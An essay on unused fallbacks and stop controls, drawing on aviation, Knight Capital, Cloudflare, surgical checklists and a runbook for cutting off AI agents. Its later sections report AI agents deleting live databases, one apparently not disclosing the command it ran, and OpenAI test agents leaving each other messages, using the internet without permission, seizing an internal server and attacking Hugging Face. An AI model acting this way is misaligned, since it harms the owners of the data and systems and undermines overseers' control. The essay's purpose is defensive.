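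Random assignment balanced the pilots but not the approaches they described. Wind shear, poor visibility and wet or icy runways were all more common in the go-around stories, so those approaches were probably more dangerous, and part of the difference in perceived risk may be accurate. The events were also about three years old on average, and a pilot who knows that a landing ended well may remember it as less risky than it seemed at the time.

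Only 4% to 7% of pilots in the two groups said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while about half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. The other half, roughly, had little official reason to expect trouble if they landed.

Managers may not have known how often this happened. Of the 128 managers in a parallel survey, 32% said they knew the industry's compliance rate, and the 34 who gave a figure estimated it at 20% on average. Many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only when it breaks two or more criteria, although the rules usually require a go-around after one. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about approaches that their managers don't want to hear about. Few managers answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

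### Plan continuation bias

Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes studied 19 airline accidents for NASA. In at least nine, they found plan continuation bias, which means pressing on with a plan that no longer fits. Their 2006 article for Flight Safety Foundation covers the crash of Southwest Airlines flight 1455 at Burbank, California, in March 2000.

Air traffic control had brought the plane in high and fast. At 1,000 feet it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The crew got automatic warnings to pull up. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits, but kept quiet because the captain was already doing everything he could to correct it. The plane touched down at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target, ran through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station across the street. Two passengers were seriously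 injured.

Berman and Dismukes give several reasons why experienced crews do this. People tend to accept a very small chance of disaster to avoid a small but certain loss, and a go-around always uses extra time and fuel. Most unstable approaches also end in a good landing, and pilots learn from each one that the rule was stricter than it had to be.

Trying to save a plan also uses up the attention the crew needs to judge whether the plan is working. The captain at Burbank said later that he'd had no idea the plane was going so fast. Evidence against a plan also often arrives in pieces. The crew of an American Airlines flight that crashed at Little Rock in 1999, killing 11 people, heard about shifting winds, then gusts, then heavy rain. Together, the reports meant that a thunderstorm had reached the airport, but the crew received them one at a time while flying the plane.

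*Continuation Bias*, an aviation safety article, cites a NASA review of 37 accidents in which almost 75% of the tactical decision errors were decisions to continue with a plan despite signs that the crew should change it. Both studies covered only accidents, so they show that continuing is common among flights that crashed, but not how often it leads to a crash.

The proposed remedies move the decision away from the busiest moment. Berman and Dismukes want crews to ask in advance how they would know their assumptions were wrong, and whether they would know in time. Blajev and Curtis suggest that the pilot not making the decision should call out "unstable" every 100 feet until the crew fixes the problem, and switch to calling "go-around" at a set point if the approach is still unstable. They think automatic alerts could do more than any other measure, because an alert doesn't depend on a busy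 pilot's judgement or a junior pilot's willingness to speak up. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant of this kind with airline pilots in a simulator and report that it improved compliance.

### The case for landing anyway

Pilots who continue an unstable approach usually land safely, as they expect. The go-around rule also treats a small deviation on a long, dry runway the same as a large one on a short, wet runway. And a stable approach doesn't guarantee a good landing, since about half of the planes that ran off the runway while landing had flown one.

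A go-around has its own dangers. The plane is low, the crew has to change power, angle and flaps quickly, and air traffic control may give unexpected instructions. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. That isn't an accident rate, and crews may be more likely to report go-arounds that went badly. In recorded flight data, crews exceeded the maximum speed for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4% in larger ones.

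Crews also get little practice at go-arounds on real flights. A short-haul pilot may fly one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. If pilots followed the rule every time, they would fly many more, most of them from approaches that would have ended safely. They might get better at go-arounds, but they would also face the risks of flying one more often.

Simulator experiments by Campbell and colleagues support part of this objection. In the first two, airline pilots had to land from various unstable positions, in turbulence and on a wet runway, and were not allowed to go around. Across the experiments, moving the go-around decision from 500 feet down to 300 made little difference to the quality of touchdowns, but moving it to 100 feet made them significantly worse. The researchers propose that crews check their approach at 1,000 and 500 feet, correct it if necessary,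 and go around if it still doesn't meet simpler criteria at 300 feet. Campbell, Zaal and Schroeder found that most pilots would accept the new criteria with minor changes, though many were uncomfortable leaving the decision so late. The results may not fully apply to airline flights, because simulator crews have no passengers or schedule to worry about and these crews flew without the autopilot.

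The objection is a good reason to loosen the criteria, but it does little to justify landing from five in six of the worst approaches, since those would break most sensible versions of the rule. An airline that keeps a trigger its pilots consider unrealistic also teaches them to treat triggers as optional.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, a faulty trading system at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

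Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning.

Knight meant the update to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. The new code also reused the yes/no flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

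Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight's procedures didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed.

Between about 8:01 on the morning of August 1 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the first one was sent, no damage had been done and Knight could have fixed the server at little cost.

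With the market open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges for shares customers had already received. SMARS made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. It was in an account that also collected unmatched trades from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

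Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders with the reused flag now switched it on there as well.

Rolling back a bad update is often a sensible first move, but here the team restored the old code while orders were still arriving with the flag set. The old code had been safe before the update because no orders carried that flag. To roll back safely, the team would have had to stop those orders first or remove Power Peg.

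Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and no one with clear authority to make that decision. Knight did eventually stop the orders, so by the definition used here it had a fallback and used it late. The order doesn't explain why the staff didn't disconnect SMARS sooner. They may have feared the consequences of cutting customers off, expected to find the fault in another minute, or not known whose decision it was. Plan continuation bias would fit the first two explanations, but the evidence isn't enough to distinguish them from the third.

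Another of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically if they lost too much. Ten months before the incident, another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

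### Cloudflare: the kill switch that caused an outage

On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. This caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. To do this, they were gradually changing how much of each web request the company's firewall could inspect. The testing tool couldn't handle the new size, and they didn't need it at the time, so they decided to switch it off.

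The kill switch disables a misbehaving rule. Cloudflare had used it several times before, but never on a rule whose action is to "execute" another set of rules. The engineers followed the standard procedure, and the software correctly skipped the rule. A later part of the program then failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist. Websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and a particular set of firewall rules began returning errors to almost every request.

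The bug had been there for years. Cloudflare's newer proxy, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, was unaffected.

The kill switch sent its change to the whole network within seconds, without the gradual rollout used for the first change. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes later. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that, and traffic was back to normal within about a minute. The rollback worked, but most of the outage had passed before anyone used it. Cloudflare's account doesn't describe what happened during those 21 minutes, so it is hard to tell whether the engineers could have acted sooner.

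Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". That is fair, though the kill switch was not used in an emergency. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so leaving it on for another hour would have done very little harm, while switching it off carried a risk that nobody had measured.

The speed of the switch is harder to judge. A gradual rollout would probably have limited the damage on December 5, but it would also slow the switch in a real emergency. An operator could test the switch in advance on every type of rule, or use the fast route only when something is causing harm. Cloudflare was already reviewing the system that spread the change, after a longer outage on November 18 that also began with a network-wide update. In 2026 it announced that it had finished the work that would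 have prevented both outages.

### A rule for when to fall back

Blajev and Curtis write that pilots should go around only when the unstable approach is riskier than the go-around. The same comparison works for an engineer who sees something odd after an update, or a person who suspects that an AI agent is damaging their files. They should fall back when

*probability of a real incident × loss avoided > cost of falling back.*

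Falling back avoids the extra damage that a real fault would do while operators investigated. It also carries an expected loss, which includes any work they would lose and the risk that the fallback itself does damage. Dividing this expected loss by the damage avoided gives a threshold. Falling back is the better choice when the probability of a real fault is above that threshold.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer expects to need thirty minutes to find out whether a strange reading is a real incident. A real incident would cost the company $2,000 a minute, or $60,000 over that time. A rollback would discard $10,000 of work and has a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, which adds $5,000 on average, for a total cost of $15,000. The threshold for rolling back immediately is therefore $15,000 ÷ $60,000, or 25%. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the incident is real, it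 makes sense to keep investigating.

Now suppose the company saves its work more often and tests its rollbacks, so that a rollback discards only $1,000 of work and has a 1% chance of causing the same damage. The cost falls to $2,000 and the threshold to about 3%. The engineer, whose suspicion is still one in five, should now roll back at once.

| Work lost in a rollback | Threshold with a 5% risk of $100,000 damage | Threshold with a 1% risk |
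|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 3% |

With these figures, saving work more often lowers the threshold more than making the rollback safer does, though the reverse could be true if the rollback were riskier.

A low threshold means a lot of false alarms. At 3%, about 29 out of 30 rollbacks at the threshold would prove unnecessary. A company that asks its engineers to justify each one will soon teach them to wait. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines have a "no fault" go-around policy, and the same reasoning applies to rollbacks.

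Stopping and rolling back also have different costs, so they need separate thresholds. If pausing an agent for half an hour costs $500 in delay and prevents the same $60,000 loss, the threshold for pausing is below 1%. The person can then investigate while nothing is getting worse, and decide afterwards whether to roll back. Knight did this in the wrong order, rolling back while SMARS was still trading. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault continued, so even a slight suspicion would have justified a very expensive disconnection.

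### What the rule assumes

The rule depends on several simplifications, and some of them change the answer.

This calculation assumes that the fallback works and ends the loss immediately. If the rollback in the first example had only an 80% chance of working, it would avoid $48,000 in losses on average instead of $60,000, and the threshold would rise from 25% to about 31%. Knight's rollback increased its losses, so the loss avoided was negative.

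It also assumes that an engineer who investigates first and finds a real incident can fix it for free. Often they will have to roll back anyway and pay the $15,000 later. Including this cost lowers the first threshold to 20%, because waiting saves the cost of a rollback only when the alarm is false.

In the example, losses build up at a steady rate, but in many agent incidents they don't. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a stop control would have saved nothing after that. In other cases, delay makes the fallback itself worse, as a longer wait would have done for Lemkin.

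Adding up average costs treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. That is reasonable for a company that can afford to lose $100,000, but not for a loss that could close the business or that money can't measure, such as a death. The aviation survey could not measure how dangerous each approach was. Without accident rates for similar approaches that ended in a landing and in a go-around, nobody can calculate the right threshold for pilots.

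The probability of a real incident is usually the least reliable estimate. The person making it may be surprised, busy and hoping to finish the job. The pilots who landed from unstable approaches remembered them as fairly safe. It's also hard to estimate the risk of a fallback that no one has tried in the present conditions, as Cloudflare's engineers discovered.

Engineers can do most of this arithmetic before an incident and turn the result into a trigger, so that nobody has to estimate a probability under pressure. Knight's existing $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating would have been a suitable trigger.

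## Emergency checklists in operating rooms, and how to write a runbook people use

Engineers need runbooks because a trigger they agree on beforehand is useful only if somebody remembers it during the incident. Some of the best experiments on whether written steps help come from surgery, where people call them crisis checklists, cognitive aids or emergency manuals. In 1924 the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed posting the steps for a cardiac arrest on the operating room wall and holding regular drills. The idea did not spread widely in the next 60 years, according to *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024).

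### What the simulation trial tested

Arriaga, Gawande and colleagues published a trial of crisis checklists in 2013. Seventeen operating room teams from three Boston-area hospitals went through 106 simulated emergencies, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with a set of checklists and the other half from memory. Three doctors then watched videos of the simulations and scored whether the teams had carried out 47 key steps, such as calling for help within a minute of an abnormal heart rhythm.

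Teams missed 6% of the steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and the difference hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario, learning and fatigue. Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, describes a team without a checklist that was more than ten minutes late in pacing a slow heart because it had chosen too weak a setting.

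The trial took place in a simulator and measured whether teams carried out the right steps, not whether patients survived. Few surgeons volunteered, so stand-ins filled most of the surgeon roles. The doctors who scored the videos could presumably see which teams had checklists. As a partial check on bias, an outside doctor who didn't know the study's purpose rescored 15% of the data.

The trial's main limit as evidence about unused fallbacks is that the researchers supplied the checklists. They put copies at the anaesthesia machine and the nurses' work area, and the team knew it was meant to use them. Nobody had to remember that a checklist existed, find it or decide that the situation was bad enough to need it. The trial therefore shows that a checklist works once a team has it. Even then, some participants put theirs down mid-crisis.

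Other experiments have the same limit. In *Evaluation of a Cognitive Aid Application to Improve Non-Technical Skills*, the researchers told the team leader to hold a tablet with the instructions on it throughout the resuscitation. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a trial in a simulated surgical ward where a cognitive aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%, but notes that most research on crisis checklists has used simulation.

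### Whether clinicians use the checklists in real emergencies

Anaesthesia staff at the University of Chicago reported using checklists in few emergencies, even after their department introduced a new set of emergency cards. For *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025) surveyed the department before and after the change. The department put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine, marked the drawers with red-bordered stickers and gave lectures on why people fail to use such cards. Staff reported using a cognitive aid in 12 of 180 emergencies (about 7%) beforehand and 15 of 155 (about 10%) afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

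The reasons staff gave for not using the cards did change. The programme had made people aware of the cards and put them within reach, and mentions of "not available", which included forgetting about the cards, fell from 50 to 17. Mentions of "another person running the crisis" fell from 25 to 13. But many staff still saw no need for a card, and mentions of "not needed" fell only from 60 to 57.

Some of them were probably right. Many of the emergencies were episodes of low blood pressure or low oxygen, which anaesthetists treat often, and the department had made no card for these. The survey also relied on memory and did not record patient outcomes. Still, being sure of the steps is weak evidence of knowing them all, since the Boston teams missed nearly a quarter when they worked from memory.

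Clinicians also used the cards differently from pilots. In 30% of the emergencies where they took out a card, they did so only after the first critical steps. Clebone and colleagues think that anaesthetists tend to look up a single item, such as a dose, and that designers should make this easy instead of expecting people to read the card from top to bottom.

In *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises*, Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2018) analysed 368 survey responses from people at American hospitals and surgical centres who had downloaded free emergency checklists. About two thirds said their facility used the checklists regularly in emergencies. That is far above the Chicago figure, but the researchers had excluded facilities that never deployed the checklists, and each respondent decided what "regularly" meant.

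The researchers asked whether facilities had taken eight steps, including adapting the checklist to the facility, testing it, training staff more than once and monitoring its use. A quarter of the respondents whose facilities had taken none of these steps reported using the checklist regularly, compared with 12 of the 13 whose facilities had taken all eight. Reported use was also higher at facilities with leadership support or time set aside for training, and at small facilities than at large ones. This doesn't prove that the steps increased use, because a hospital with enthusiastic staff is likely both to take the steps and to use the checklist.

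Assigning one person to read the runbook may also help. *Operating Room Emergency Manuals Improve Patient Safety*, a review, describes a simulation study in which teams with a manual completed almost twice as many tasks, and followed the protocol even more closely when they had a dedicated reader.

### Acting before the diagnosis

Most crisis checklists are for a named emergency, such as air embolism, so a team has to work out what is wrong before it can choose one. The Boston set also had checklists for unexplained low blood pressure and low oxygen, which a team could start without a diagnosis. Nuclear plants had introduced similar procedures decades earlier.

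In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that under the procedures of the time, workers had to diagnose an accident's cause before they could tell which steps to follow, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure.

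The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) describes what replaced event-oriented procedures, which were each written for one cause, such as a particular broken pipe. A symptom-oriented procedure starts from a reading outside its safe limits and gives the actions that bring it back, whatever the cause. Some countries instead grouped the readings by safety function, such as cooling, or combined them all into a description of the plant's state. All of these newer methods let operators act before diagnosing the cause, and they cover combinations of failures that nobody had thought to write a procedure for.

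The IAEA says the early actions "need not be an optimum response". They only have to keep the plant safe until the operators know enough to choose a better one.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* objects that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who look at only a few readings may still respond badly. Partly for this reason, many plants used both kinds of procedure. In one country, operators followed the procedure for the cause they had identified, while a technical adviser watched the plant's overall state and told them to switch procedures if it reached set limits. This protects against a wrong diagnosis, but the plant has to make sure the two sets of instructions don't contradict each other.

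Software engineers have a similar practice. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) recommends preparing a few actions that reduce the harm from many kinds of outage and that engineers can use without fully understanding the problem. The most common is rollback. Others include moving traffic away from a failing data centre and blocking a user whose requests are crashing the system. An engineer who looks for the cause before taking one of these actions prolongs the harm to users.

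Rollback is often a good first guess because many outages begin with a change. Google's reliability engineers put the share at roughly 70% in *Tenets of SRE*, an O'Reilly excerpt from their book on running large services. Undoing the latest change may fix a smaller share of outages, since the fault can come from an older change or do damage that a rollback can't repair.

Mace accepts that some diagnosis is still necessary. If a bad update is spreading from one data centre to the next, moving traffic to the next one helps only until the update arrives there. A general mitigation can also do harm, as Knight Capital's rollback did. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, during which Google engineers tried a risky way to reduce load and set off a chain of further failures. It advises matching the risk of the mitigation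 to the severity of the outage.

By that standard, cutting off an agent's access is usually a good step to take before diagnosing the problem, because the main downside is lost time. Restoring a backup over the damaged database is better left until after the diagnosis, because it can destroy data that survived.

### Whether playbooks make repairs three times faster

Google's engineers call their runbooks playbooks. According to the O'Reilly excerpt, writing one in advance produces "roughly a 3x improvement" in average repair time compared with "winging it".

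The excerpt bases the threefold estimate on experience and gives no data, so it is unclear how many incidents the estimate covers or how anyone measured it. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the engineer it describes is "practiced" and also has a playbook. Companies also tend to write playbooks for faults they have seen before, which are probably quicker to fix anyway. Strömberg writes in *The anatomy of a great playbook entry* that the threefold figure matches his own experience, but this is still an opinion rather than a measurement.

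A company would have trouble checking the figure against its own records. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that average repair times are a poor guide to whether a change in practice has helped. Outages vary so much in length that one or two long ones can dominate a year's average.

The surgical trial is better evidence that written steps help people under pressure than Google's estimate is. But the trial counted missed steps instead of minutes, so it doesn't support Google's figure for how much they help.

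### Matrix.org, 2025: a restore that deleted the working database

On September 2, 2025, engineers at Matrix.org, which runs a public server for the Matrix messaging network, deleted their live database while trying to restore its spare. The server was down for about 24 hours.

The 51-terabyte database was on two machines, db-01 and db-02, and db-02 was the primary that morning. After a disk dropped out during work to add storage, the engineers made db-01 the primary and rebuilt db-02's storage, which left it empty. At 17:25 UTC they started restoring db-02 from a backup, using a command from their written procedures.

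1. They ran the command from inside the database folder. It also tried to write a log file there, which failed and stopped the restore after it had created a few folders.
2. They moved to another folder and ran it again. This time the restore refused to start because the database folder was no longer empty.
3. They set out to delete the leftovers on db-02, and deleted the database folder on db-01.

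This is nearly the same mistake as GitLab's in 2017, since the engineers again thought they were clearing a machine that held nothing of value. The two servers had swapped roles four hours earlier, and none of the three people working together on the restore caught the error in time.

The written command was correct, but it failed, and the engineers were apparently improvising when the accident happened. A safer procedure would state which folder to start in, what a failed attempt leaves behind and how to remove it, and would make the engineer check the server's role before deleting anything. Matrix.org considered changing the terminal's background colour according to the server's role, and wrapping the delete command in a protective script.

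The backups worked and Matrix.org lost no data, but the restore also hit a bug in the backup software that stopped it from applying the daily backups on top of the weekly one. Matrix.org had found this bug in a recovery test and fixed it on the test server but not on the database servers, so the engineers had to patch the software during the outage. Replaying the final 18 hours of changes then took five and a half hours instead of the expected three.

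### A runbook for an agent that is deleting data

After the surgical trial, participants asked who should read the checklist, who could call for it, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. A runbook should answer these questions before an incident. The example below is for a company whose agents have their own accounts on a live database. The company would fill in the addresses and numbers.

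| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Data or backups are disappearing from a live system, an agent has access to it, and nobody can tell you within one minute who ordered the deletion. |
| First action | Press "Cut off agents". Do not message the agent first. |
| Who may act | Anyone who sees the trigger. You need no approval, and a false alarm is fine. Then phone the on-call engineer. |
| Where the control is | At the top of [address], which works on a phone. If the page is down, call the hosting company on [number]. |
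| What to preserve | Do not restart, tidy up or restore anything yet. Pause the automatic deletion of old backups. Save the agent's log and a copy of the database files, including the change log. |
| How to confirm the stop | Check in the database that no agent is connected and that nothing more disappears for five minutes. If data is still disappearing, block all changes to the database. |
| When to restart | When the on-call engineer knows what allowed the deletion, has checked the restored data and has removed the agent's permission to delete. |

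The trigger describes what a person can see and does not require proof that an agent is responsible. That proof may take a while to get. Replit's agent, for example, did not at first mention the command it had run. People and programs often delete data for good reasons, so the trigger excludes deletions that somebody can explain. The one-minute limit is a judgement call, and a company that rarely deletes data could drop it. The threshold for acting can be low because pausing does little harm.

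A single button is better than a list of commands because the order matters. On many databases, disabling an account blocks new connections but leaves existing ones open, and an agent whose connection is closed can reconnect if its account still works. The button should therefore disable the accounts first and then close the connections. It should cut off every agent, so that nobody has to diagnose which one is at fault first. The company has to build the button in advance, and Mace warns that making a simple emergency button takes a lot of work. The instruction not to message the agent is there because Summer Yue lost time doing so.

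The runbook lets anyone act because Knight Capital's staff had no clear authority to disconnect its trading system, and because the Chicago clinicians often didn't use the cards when someone else was in charge. It mentions false alarms so that nobody hesitates for fear of being blamed for one.

The control and the runbook must not depend on the system that is failing. In February 2017 a fault at Google logged millions of users out of their accounts. Walcer and colleagues write that staff had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services. A printed runbook and a phone number avoid that dependence. The button should also work on a phone, so that people don't have to run to a computer as Yue did.

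Preserving the evidence comes before repair because a hurried repair can destroy what is left. The Railway customer docrocket-mad copied the database's files before restarting anything, and still had a chance of recovering the deleted tables. Matrix.org's engineers likewise made the damaged disk read-only after their mistake. Backups expire, so someone has to suspend their deletion. The agent's log helps an engineer choose which point in time to restore.

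The person confirming the stop should look at the database, because an agent can be wrong about what it has done. The five-minute check also answers the objection to symptom-based procedures. If data keeps disappearing after all the agents are cut off, the cause may be a faulty script, an intruder or a deletion job that the agent started earlier. Blocking all changes to the database would stop most of these, but it isn't the first action because it will probably take the company's app offline.

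Restarting needs stricter conditions than stopping, as the captain of Lion Air flight 043 found when he turned the electric trim back on too soon. The engineer should restore the data to a new database so that nobody has to delete anything to make room for it.

This runbook would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database, but it could have protected whatever the agent had not yet reached. Its design is based on other fields and on single incidents, so a company should test it before relying on it.

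### The objection that runbooks go stale

One objection to runbooks is that they go out of date. The example has two blanks for addresses and numbers, and the entries in both will eventually be wrong. The tools also change, so a runbook written for Replit in July 2025 would now list the wrong kind of rollback for live data.

Keeping runbooks up to date is a real problem, and a good argument against long ones. Strömberg advises leaving out anything that would be a burden to update. Starting from symptoms also helps, because one page can cover many causes, which leaves fewer pages to maintain. Nuclear plants switched to symptom-based procedures partly to limit the number of procedures.

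Details that change often are better kept in software, where a machine can test them. If the button contains the list of agent accounts, an automatic test can press it every night in a test environment and check that the agents lose access. The test has to use the same version of the button that the live system uses, or it may pass while the live button is broken, as Matrix.org's recovery tests did.

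People need to try the runbook too, because a nightly test can't show whether a new employee will find the page. Mace recommends requiring people to practice with the emergency tools before they get access to live systems. A small company may not have time for this. If so, a one-page runbook that someone tries twice a year is probably more useful than a thorough one that nobody opens.

Some of the benefit comes from writing the runbook. Gawande and colleagues report that hospitals adapting the surgical checklists discovered problems with their equipment and procedures. One hospital used the project to get the emergency carts and drugs the checklists called for. A company may similarly discover that it has no stop control when it tries to write down where the control is.

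## The Davis escalator and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: who is expected to stop it

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

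Anyone could stop the escalator without permission, just as the sample runbook for AI agents lets anyone who sees the trigger press the button. The control worked and was close by, but the person who finally used it worked for the transit authority. People who are allowed to use a control may not feel entitled to use it, or may feel entitled but not obliged. In most American states, a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a stranger.

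### Why the riders may not have pressed the button

Perez, drawing on reports by the Boston Globe and NBC Boston, writes that riders walked past on the staircase next to the escalator, and that two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

Surveillance video recorded what people did, but their reasons are conjecture. Some may have thought McCluskey was drunk or asleep. Others may not have noticed the button, or may have thought it was for staff. People may also have assumed somebody else had already called for help. That would be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could.

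The two people who pulled at him saw that he needed help and tried to free him by hand while the escalator was still running, so indifference is a poor explanation for why they didn't stop it. They probably didn't think of the button or didn't know it was there. Perez also cites a study by Philpot and colleagues of security-camera footage, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. That finding is only loosely relevant, because a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator.

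Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, responded by telling people that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The MBTA also began showing riders on station screens where to find the stop buttons, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In neighbouring Cambridge, the city's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator.

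On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, and she escaped with a hand injury. The publicity may have helped, but that person was also right in front of her when she reached the bottom, probably within a step or two of the button. By contrast, many of the people who passed McCluskey would have come across a man who was already on the ground.

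### When OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into computer systems when agents in the tests attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part.

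The table shows when people noticed something and what they did about it. Most entries come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
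| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
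| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | At 12:03 UTC an alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. At 17:37 responders began stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. |
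| July 21 | OpenAI made its role public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after Hugging Face stopped it and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The two companies were in contact on July 17, but neither knew then that the agents were OpenAI's.

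OpenAI's first public account made its detection sound better than it was. In a statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the agents' route into Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the July 19 alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it to the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats the week's delay as one of the report's main findings.

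The dates for OpenAI's response come from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope.

Hugging Face was slow too, although it had much less warning. Its security tools produced several signals during the attack, but the alerts' priority was too low for anyone to connect them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). About 58 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data from a Hugging Face server, early on a Saturday, and the agents' last recorded action on Monday. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

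### Whether OpenAI had a stop it didn't use

During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could end its own tests without outside approval, as it did on July 19, but it did not know a stop was needed. Hugging Face knew it was under attack, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. It couldn't end the tests that were running them, and it didn't know whom to ask.

This is still an unused fallback by the definition used here, because the stop would have worked during the attack. It went unused because the need for it was not recognized. At Davis, by contrast, the people who could see the danger were standing next to the control.

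On June 27 OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' activity and could have stopped the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain the advice. The activity may have looked normal for the test, since probing a company's network is less alarming from an agent whose job is to find security holes than from one whose job is to sort invoices.

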